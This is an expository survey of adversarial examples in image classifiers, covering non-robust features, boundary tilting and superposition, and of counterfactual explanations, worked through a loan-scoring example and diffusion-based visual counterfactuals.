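In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the work published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained traces of robust features. An attack may shift a cat's ears very slightly towards a deer's, and if the labels are otherwise random, even a slight shift is informative. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It reached 23.5% on the test photographs after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the next-class version. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the next-class version, where a classifier that relied on the visible content would consistently give wrong answers. The 63.3% from the random version therefore overstates how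 well a classifier can do with non-robust features alone, but the objection doesn't apply to the 43.7% from the next-class version.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is harder to defend. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one can produce a feature that meets the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that such a mixture could not explain their results. In the next-class images, an attack would flip only the useless part, so a network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class. The case for non-robust features therefore rests on the training experiments rather than on the definition.

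A network can also learn from wrong labels when the images are unchanged. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, used it to label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace describes this as distillation, in which one network acquires what another has learned by training on its answers. Even a network trained on pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier had labelled as digits, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

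Engstrom and colleagues replied that passing on features is what they meant. If the first network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network trained on that label learns that green backgrounds are common in frog photographs. Their reply seems right, but anyone can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels doesn't prove that the features are imperceptible. The next-class experiment is again the better evidence that they are.

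Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial inputs from which a new network learns almost nothing about classifying ordinary photographs correctly. The attack pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others, trained separately on the same data, on the correct one. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, it produced the target class 98.6% of the time in the intended network but only 0.8% of the time in a freshly trained one, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these inputs, the new network classified only 2.5% of the test photographs correctly, and 75.9% of its answers followed the visible content.

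Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial inputs come from useful features. They saw the result as further support for the link with transfer, because the inputs from which networks learned nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer. They also repeated that networks trained on their next-class images prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones. This preference looks less general in Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD. At 8/255, the new network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of the test photographs, and for 40.4% it gave the answer it would have learned from the visible content of the training images. Both kinds of feature were evidently available to learn, and which one dominated depended on the set-up.

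### Pockets, lines and tilted boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" that are extremely rare but close to almost every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gives the opposite answer for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, yet it makes errors arbitrarily close to every input. They ask why training would ever produce such a rule. A result from Goodfellow and colleagues also suggests that adversarial inputs occupy broader regions than pockets. When they followed the gradient-sign direction away from a digit, the wrong answer stayed the same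 over a wide range.

Tanay and Griffin also criticised the linear account, because adding inputs increases both the effect of an attack and the score it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as strong. This shows that resolution alone doesn't matter, but enlarging an image adds no new information, so the test is not quite the same as a problem with more independent inputs.

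Their other example is harder to rebut. Each image has a left half of random noise and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise. The change that flips its answer turns the black half grey and then white, so a person's answer changes too. The changed images are therefore counterfactual inputs, and the classifier has no adversarial ones even though it is linear.

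Deep networks are not very linear either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the path from an image to its adversarial version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. It reports that the path crosses many of them, and that gradient-sign directions tend to cross more than random directions do. The sum ε·m·n is still correct for a linear model, and the gradient-sign method still works on deep networks. But linearity alone doesn't guarantee adversarial inputs, and it doesn't accurately describe deep networks along the paths where attacks succeed.

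Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts. Suppose people classify inputs by x₁ alone, and every input in the data has x₁ near 1 or −1 and x₂ within 0.01 of zero. A model that outputs plus when x₁ + 20x₂ > 0 classifies every input correctly, because x₂ shifts the sum by at most 0.2. Yet lowering x₂ from 0 to −0.06 flips the model's answer at (1, 0). The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly varies, so testing on ordinary data would not reveal the problem. Tanay and Griffin regard the strongest adversarial inputs as a symptom of overfitting and recommend more regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

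Ilyas and colleagues object that a tilt along an uninformative direction could not teach a new network to recognise deer. Such a tilt can still make a network fragile, as another of Nakkiran's experiments shows. Each image was all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

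### Superposition

A more recent explanation of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap. Raising one feature then slightly changes the reading of others. If a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those by 0.05 changes the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it larger by activating many together.

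Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when each one is active less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with different levels of sparsity and found that those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

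Gorton and Lewis could do only the second of these tests on ResNet18, a standard image network, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the gradient-sign method raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a sharp rise. The reconstruction errors are weak evidence too, since adversarial training might simplify a network's activity in other ways that make it easier to reconstruct.

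Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the true label is always known, so they could check whether a change to an input had altered it. Each input consists of several groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. A network with fewer dimensions than classes was vulnerable to adversarial inputs. When the network had one dimension per class, they found no adversarial inputs in 1,000 attempts at any attack size they tried, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

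They also derived the best attack from the overlaps. To raise the score of class k relative to class j, the input should be changed in proportion to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. PGD found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network like theirs, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which makes the close match less surprising.

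When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes tended to occur together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks settled on nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Every number in these inputs counts towards the correct label, so the attacks did not depend on patterns that the true labelling ignores. Transfer therefore seems possible without the kind of feature that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

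In image classifiers, the pattern of overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to pass everything through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, so overlap can't fully explain them. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but that they have not shown it to be necessary. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it may be the primary cause, but acknowledge that their experiments can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

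Superposition may be compatible with the mislabelled-image result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, and that a new network can learn from these. The disagreement is then about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data that a small change can reverse, whereas in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with.

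### What an adversarial input explains

An adversarial input shows that a particular change is enough to alter the model's answer, but not why the model gave its original answer. If adding a faint pattern to a picture of a cat changes the label from "cat" to "deer", the model may have based its original label on the cat's ears, its fur or another faint pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation limited to things people can recognise may look sensible but misdescribe the model. A faithful explanation would have to include the non-robust features, so it would look like noise.

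A single adversarial input isn't enough to determine its cause either. Nakkiran's inputs and those from ordinary PGD fooled their intended network almost equally often, and only tests on other networks distinguished them. The right way to repair the model depends on the cause. Stopping the training earlier was enough for the black and white squares, but it would not remove a pattern that really does predict the label. If superposition is the cause, making the network robust may mean storing fewer features and losing some of its abilities.

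## Counterfactual explanations of a refused loan

After a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may care less about how its model works than about what would have changed the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people this information about automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. They were responding to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which mentions explanations of automated decisions only in a passage that isn't legally binding. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that counterfactual explanations can do this without the bank disclosing how its model works.

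The term "counterfactual" comes from philosophy. In an account that Freiesleben traces to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Lewis admitted that the notion of similarity between worlds was the weak point of his theory. Wachter and colleagues replaced worlds with model inputs and similarity with a distance, which is the weak point of their method too.

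To find an explanation, they search for the altered application x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ·(f(x′) − y′)²

Here x is the original application, x′ is the altered version, d is the distance between them, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The number λ sets how much weight a wrong score gets relative to distance. Szegedy and colleagues solved the same problem to make a network label photographs "ostrich".

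### An applicant with one loan and no pets

Freiesleben imagines a bank whose online form asks about salary, open loans and pets, among other things. Suppose its model uses these three and computes

score = 0.5·salary − open loans + 0.25·pets − 1.5

with salary in units of €10,000, and the bank approves any application that scores 0 or above. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has one open loan and no pets scores 2 − 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the bank refuses. Any of three changes would have reversed the decision:

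- Earning €10,000 more raises the score to 0.
- Declaring two pets also raises it to 0.
- Closing the open loan raises it to 0.5.

Whether each changed input is counterfactual or adversarial depends on how humans would label it. Suppose experienced loan officers use the same formula as the model but leave out pets, which have no bearing on repayment. They would approve the applicant with the higher salary or without the open loan, so both inputs are counterfactual. They would still refuse the applicant with two pets, so that input is adversarial.

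The five kinds of input describe what is on the form, whether or not it is true. In Freiesleben's version the applicant lies about the pets, but the input would be adversarial even if she really bought two dogs. A false salary of €50,000 would be fraud but not an adversarial input, because an officer who read the same form would approve it too.

With squared straight-line distance, the search has an exact solution. Let w = (0.5, −1, 0.25) be the model's weights, so that ‖w‖² = 1.3125, and let m = 0.5 be the amount by which the score falls short. If fractions are allowed, the best change is

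δ = λm/(1 + λ‖w‖²) · w

At λ = 1 this raises the score only to −0.22, and at λ = 10 to −0.04. The score approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so Wachter and colleagues increase λ until the result is close enough. In the limit, the applicant would have to earn about €1,900 more, close 0.38 of a loan and acquire 0.1 of a pet.

### How the distance decides the explanation

This advice is useless because squaring makes several small changes cheaper than one large one. Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance as a first choice:

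d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median. Adding absolute differences instead of squares tends to produce changes to only one or two features, which are easier to communicate. Dividing by the MAD makes a change of a given size add less to the sum if the feature varies widely between people.

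The table compares the three changes under four versions of this distance, with loans and pets restricted to whole numbers. The MADs are invented.

| How the distance is measured | €10,000 more salary | One loan fewer | Two pets more | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, salary in €10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | salary or loan |
| No weights, salary in €1,000 | 10 | 1 | 2 | loan |
| MADs of €20,000, 1 loan, 1 pet | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | salary |
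| MADs of €10,000, 1 loan, 3 pets | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | pets |

The model is the same in every row. Without weights, even the choice of currency unit affects the explanation. Weighting by the MAD removes that problem, but the explanation then depends on who else has applied. In the last row, the number of pets varies widely among applicants, so the bank would tell this applicant to get two pets. The formula also fails if more than half of the applicants have no pets, because the MAD is then zero.

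Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unweighted straight-line distance, and race held to one of its two permitted values, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far above the top of the usual scale. It tended to change the grade average because its numbers are smaller. After they rescaled the features, the search returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the MAD-weighted distance, it returned an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

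For both Black students in their examples, the explanation also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves out race isn't evidence that race had no effect, since it describes only one way to change the prediction. They suggest offering several different explanations for this reason, and because the closest change may involve something a person can't alter. In the loan example, a bank that did so would probably mention the salary, the open loan and the pets, and the applicant would learn that the model uses pets, which it shouldn't.

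### Are these adversarial examples?

Wachter and colleagues knew that their search resembled an adversarial attack. They discuss DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". However, they thought published attacks used unsuitable distances, which spread the change over many variables. The altered images also seemed to them to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so did not represent possible worlds.

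Neither reservation separates the pets from the salary. Declaring two pets changes a single feature, and plenty of people on €40,000 have two pets.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reservations for images as well. Some attacks change only one pixel, and others still work after someone has printed the image and photographed it with a cheap camera. They conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that counterfactual explanations are helpful and adversarial examples baffling only because of what their features mean to people. An applicant knows what a salary is, but nobody can understand why a picture was classified as a building from the redness of one pixel. They therefore think that the same search produces poor explanations when run on pixels, unless researchers can first find meaningful features inside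 the network.

But "pets" is as meaningful a word as "salary", so on this account the two-pets input is a good explanation. Browne and Swift say that a counterfactual naming race or gender explains a hiring decision, even if it only provides a reason to disregard the result. Similarly, an applicant who learns that two pets would have secured the loan has grounds for a complaint. Their account predicts whether she will understand the change, but it doesn't distinguish an approval that loan officers would endorse from one they would not.

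Freiesleben considers that difference the main one, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He argues this by imagining a perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one. Someone could still search for the closest input that it classifies differently and find, say, a 9 that looks like the original 3. But the 9 would be classified correctly, as would every other input with a true label. The classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

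Removing the pets from the bank's formula makes the model perfect by the officers' standard. Salary and loans can still change its answer, so it still has counterfactual explanations, but no change is adversarial. This assumes that a change is adversarial only if it makes the model disagree with the officers. Under DeepFool's definition, the smallest change to an input that changes the model's answer is adversarial, even for a perfect classifier. That definition is consistent, but someone using it couldn't say what improved when the bank dropped the pets.

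A remark by Browne and Swift about why explanations matter raises a harder objection. Others can check a classifier's label for a photograph, but a bank's model determines what happens to the applicant, and Browne and Swift see no ground truth independent of its decision. If they were right, no loan application could be misclassified, and the two-pets input would not be adversarial. Their claim seems too strong, because the bank decides who gets a loan but not who repays, and it eventually finds out whether the people it approves do. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so those labels have to come from judgement, like that of the officers in the example.

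Freiesleben adds proximity as a lesser difference. An attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough, but a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, because any unnecessary change will look like a cause. Suppose the bank told a woman that it would have approved a man who earned €50,000. Even if this were true of a model that ignores gender, it would mislead her into thinking that her gender mattered. By this criterion, whether the two-pets input is a counterfactual depends on the distance, and in the last row of the table it is both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial input. Freiesleben accepts such overlaps, and he rejects definitions based on purpose, such as explaining versus deceiving, because the same input would then count as one or the other depending on the intentions of whoever used it.

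### When the two searches give the same result

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results are in practice. They began with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and squared straight-line distance. The search for an explanation and two well-known attacks then all move the input in the direction of w, and differ only in how far they go:

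| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search, with target score s | (s − f(x))/(λ + ‖w‖²) · w |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, with strength c | c · w |
| DeepFool | −f(x)/‖w‖² · w |

In this version λ multiplies the distance instead of the error in the score, so a smaller λ brings the score closer to the target. When s = 0 and c = −f(x)/‖w‖², the three changes become identical as λ shrinks to zero. For the loan applicant this c is 0.38, and all three methods recommend the same change, a tenth of a pet. The paper states that the methods agree at a particular value of λ, but its derivation drops a factor of 1/λ, and they agree only in the limit. In the loan example the stated value would be 4.2, which leaves the applicant's score at −0.38.

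For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between an explanation and an attack on the same input. The bounds are smaller when the input's score is already near the target and when the score changes slowly as the input changes. In the linear case, the gap between the explanation and Carlini and Wagner's attack is exactly

|(s − f(x))/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖

C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, and NAE, an attack, both use a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic data. Each looks for the smallest change to the code that alters the classifier's output. If they share a generative model and every feature is allowed to change, their objectives are the same. Their results can still differ because both search by random sampling, but the distance between the results is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances each method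 had to search and L is the largest factor by which the generative model can stretch a distance.

The experiments used data on income, bail decisions and credit applications. No result exceeded its bound, though the bounds were loose on the income data. Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical. These are the averages for a neural network trained on the income data:

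| | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Of the attacks, each explanation method most resembles those that search in the same way, so the search technique seems to matter more than the purpose. However, the experiment removed most of what might have distinguished explanations from attacks. Every method used straight-line distance instead of MAD-weighted distance and could change any feature, including age and race.

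Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether lenders who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Their measurements compare changed inputs only with each other, never with a human label, so they can't answer the question. In the loan example, a bank tricks its own model if it recommends having two pets, but not if it recommends earning a higher salary.

### Finding the closest change

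Finding the closest change that would reverse a refusal is easy for linear models and decision trees but hard for many other models, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, a review by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026). The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for combinations of several models, even linear ones. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

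Even a nearly optimal answer can be hard to find in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues studied the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, for models with only yes-or-no inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.

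These results concern the hardest cases, and a bank whose model uses only three features can try every combination. But a form with 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ possible answers, so software for larger models relies on searches that may stop at a good change rather than the best one. Wachter and colleagues restart theirs from several random points and keep the best result. Under Freiesleben's proximity criterion, the output of such a search may not be a counterfactual, and nobody may be able to check. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonably close and useful explanation instead of the closest one. That seems sensible, provided the software also removes any change that isn't needed to get the new answer.

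### What an applicant can rely on

A counterfactual explanation holds only while everything else stays the same. If the applicant raises her salary to €50,000 but also takes out another loan, her score is −1. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what stronger guarantees are possible. They list nine properties that an explanation method might have, prove that seven combinations of them are impossible, and derive five types of explanation from the combinations that remain.

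The loan example shows two of the types. Suppose nobody has more than three open loans. A salary of €90,000 then guarantees approval whatever else is on the form, since 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 = 0. Amgoud and Cooper call this a sceptical sufficient reason. A salary of €50,000 is only a credulous reason, because it gets this applicant approved with her other answers unchanged. They prove that every method which picks the closest input with a different answer gives credulous reasons. Sceptical reasons are safer to act on, but they tend to require larger changes and don't always exist. One of the impossible combinations is always finding an explanation, using only values the applicant doesn't already have, and guaranteeing a different answer whatever the other features are.

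Amgoud and Cooper also define necessary reasons, which are parts of the original application that would change the decision if they were changed in any way. These reasons can be short, and Amgoud and Cooper think they better match what people want from an explanation. This applicant has none, because she would still be refused if her salary were €30,000 instead of €40,000, or if she had two open loans instead of one.

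Freiesleben points out that an applicant who follows the advice may need years to reach the required salary, and by then she will be older and the bank may use a different algorithm. A minimal change is especially likely to fail under a new model because it stops right at the old boundary. If retraining lowers the weight on salary from 0.5 to 0.45, an applicant with €50,000 and one loan scores −0.25, and the bank refuses her again. If she had closed the loan instead, she would have scored 0.3 and been accepted.

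Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter problem in which the change must work for every model in a set of plausible variations. If the salary weight could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.5, the applicant must earn about €55,600 instead of €50,000. The higher target makes approval more certain but is harder to reach. Computing such a change is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how easily small changes alter their answers. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues tested this on images and text in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026). They used pretrained networks to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. A search then moved each embedding towards the next most likely class, within a fixed distance and number of steps. On handwritten digits, two models whose accuracy differed by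 about 1 percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search changed the answer. On film reviews, two models with almost equal accuracy differed by 19 points.

Part of these gaps could come from the embeddings, because the same distance may be long in one embedding and short in another. But when Gemou and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the linear classifier, the success of the search still varied, while accuracy changed little. So an applicant's chance of getting a modest recommendation could depend on training details that a bank would not notice from its accuracy figures.

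They distinguish changes that end near real examples of the new class from changes that cross the boundary into a region with little data. They measure local data support by the distance to the 20th nearest example of the new class. A check like this would help a bank spot unrealistic changes. Someone who earns €10,000 and has one open loan would need eight pets for approval, and few approved applicants look like that. Data support is evidence that an input is realistic, but a realistic input can still be adversarial. For example, the check would probably not catch the applicant with two pets, because many approved people are likely to have two pets and a slightly higher salary.

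Another option is to change the model instead of filtering its explanations. "Counterfactual Training" (2026) runs the search for counterfactuals while the model is still learning, and adjusts the model so that the resulting explanations are plausible and involve things people can change. The paper reports that this also makes models more resistant to attack. In the loan example, training would ideally set the weight on pets to zero and leave the weights on salary and loans unchanged.

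If the norm ball in ordinary adversarial training included a €10,000 raise, the training would teach the model to keep refusing an applicant whom the loan officers would now approve. A borderline applicant ought to be near the boundary, which is also why Freiesleben rejects a proposal to measure a model's robustness on data like salaries and loans by how far its counterfactuals are from the original inputs.

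### "Even if" explanations

A bank could also describe changes that would have made no difference. "Even if you had earned €49,000, we would have refused" is true of the original applicant, whose score would have been −0.05. Such statements are called semifactuals. Artelt and colleagues note that they have received much less attention than counterfactuals and have no agreed definition. Some researchers look for the largest change that leaves the model's answer the same. Others look for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever the other features are. For ReLU networks, this is believed to be even harder than finding the closest counterfactual.

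Semifactuals resemble invariant inputs because the model's answer stays the same in both, but the definition of a semifactual doesn't depend on the human label. Take an applicant with a salary of €50,000, one open loan and two pets, whom both the model and the officers approve. "Even if you had had only one pet, we would have approved you" is a true semifactual, and the officers would also approve this applicant, so the changed input is locally robust. "Even if you had earned only €40,000, we would have approved you" is also true, because the model's score would be exactly 0. But the officers would now refuse, so this input is invariant. The applicant may find the second statement reassuring, but it is evidence to the bank that two pets can make up for €10,000 of missing salary in its model.

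## Counterfactual images for image classifiers

A counterfactual explanation of a photograph's label is another photograph, so it is useful only if people can see what has changed. The smallest change that flips an ordinary classifier's answer usually fails this test, because tiny shifts to thousands of pixels can add up to a new label while changing the pixel values less in total than repainting an ear would. When Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, altered images to make an ordinary network predict a new class, its confidence in that class immediately became very high, but the only visible change was fine-grained noise.

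The noise is a correct solution to the search problem that attacks and explanations share. But it doesn't help a developer find out whether the network recognises zebras by their stripes or by the grass around them. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the restricted problem as

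minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here f is positive for the original class and negative for the other, and M is the set of realistic images. Nobody has a formula for M, so another network or a specially trained classifier has to approximate it.

### Searching with a robust classifier

Augustin, Meinke and Hein wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. They define the counterfactual image for a target class t as the image z that maximises pₜ(z), the classifier's confidence in t, within a straight-line distance ε of the original. This is a targeted attack with a large ε. Small changes have little effect on a robust classifier, so its confidence rises only when the search builds up a larger pattern, which tends to look like part of the target class. If ε is large enough, they point out, the result isn't adversarial, because the true class has changed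 or become ambiguous.

Ordinary adversarial training leaves networks confident about images that contain none of their classes. The training method RATIO adds a second worst-case search around unrelated images and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes there. On CIFAR-10, a RATIO network labelled 93.5% of clean photographs correctly, and 70.5% when an attacker could move each one by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. A network trained at the same radius with adversarial training alone scored 94.0% and 65.0%. Average confidence on unrelated images was 33.9% for RATIO and 55.2% for adversarial training alone.

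Counterfactual images made with a robust classifier explain only that classifier, and robust classifiers are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, images made with a robust replacement don't explain the decisions of the classifier the hospital uses.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set out to explain any ImageNet classifier, robust or not. Their method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. After t steps of added noise, a photograph x₀ becomes

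xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls towards zero as t grows. The diffusion model predicts ε from xₜ, which makes it possible to work back to a clean image one step at a time. To generate a new picture, one normally starts from pure noise. DVCE starts from the photograph to be explained:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200.
2. Estimate the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images, so it needs this estimate.
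3. Compute the gradient that raises the log of the classifier's probability for the target class, and the gradient that increases the ℓ1 distance from the original.
4. Scale both to length 1 and combine them: g = 0.1·g_class − 0.15·g_distance.
5. The diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, less noisy image. Replace μ with μ + Σ·‖μ‖·g.
6. Draw the next image from a normal distribution around this mean, and go back to step 2 until no noise is left.

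The late start preserves the layout of the photograph, and the ℓ1 penalty favours changes to few pixels. Step 4 removes the gradients' original lengths, so the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. Augustin and colleagues found no single setting of Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method, that worked across images. The estimate in step 2 is a weak point. In discussing a related method, *FiRe* (2026) warns that one-step estimates of the clean image can be inaccurate enough to make the classifier's gradient unstable.

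These steps are sufficient for a robust classifier. An ordinary one still produces tiny, meaningless changes, because its gradient is too noisy to guide the diffusion model. Augustin and colleagues therefore bring in a robust classifier as a helper. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and w the gradient of the helper. If the angle between v and w is at most 30°, they use w as g_class. Otherwise they use the direction of

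u = cos 30° · v̂ + sin 30° · ŵ⊥

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ŵ⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, also scaled to length 1. They call this cone projection, since the permitted directions form a cone around v. A small step along u raises the explained classifier's log-probability 87% as fast as a step of the same length along its own gradient, 87% being cos 30°. Augustin and colleagues state that the projected direction always raises it. Their published formula has an exception, as it reverses the step when the two gradients are more than 120° apart.

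### Scores, ratings and unintended cues

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion and with SVCE, which changes pixels directly while staying within a fixed distance of the original image. They measured validity by the classifier's average confidence in the target class, and closeness to the original by several distances, including LPIPS. LPIPS compares images using a network's internal features, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

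They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. A method that left every photograph unchanged would get an excellent FID. To prevent this, they split the classes into two groups, turned images from each group into classes from the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the new classes. Under this test, unchanged photographs had an FID of 41.5.

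They also asked 20 volunteers, researchers in machine learning and related fields, which images had meaningful features of the target class, which looked realistic, and which showed subtle but understandable changes.

| | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance from original | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Average confidence in target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
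| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Rated meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Rated realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Rated subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism partly because it sometimes changed almost nothing. For its siamang-to-gorilla image, 80% of the raters judged the result realistic and 20% judged it meaningful. The ℓ2 distances show how far these images are from minimal changes, since shifting every value in a 256 by 256 colour photograph by 1/255 produces a distance of only about 1.7.

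The question about meaningful features is the closest the study came to asking people for a label. More than a third of the DVCE ratings on this question were negative, although the classifier was very confident on average, so some of these images are probably not counterfactual inputs. The ratings in the table do not test the cone projection, since all the images come from a robust classifier. For ordinary classifiers, the evidence consists of example pictures.

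Those examples exposed unintended cues. When the target was "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the robust classifier's images contained human hands and faces. Its images for "white shark" contained the bars of a diving cage. Flowers raised the confidence of the robust classifier and two ordinary ones in "bee", even without a bee in the image. A tiger's face raised their confidence in "tiger cat", and Augustin and colleagues found that the training photographs for that class included tigers, which have their own class. The robust classifier's images for "granny smith", a kind of apple, also contained lettering, but the two ordinary classifiers' images didn't.

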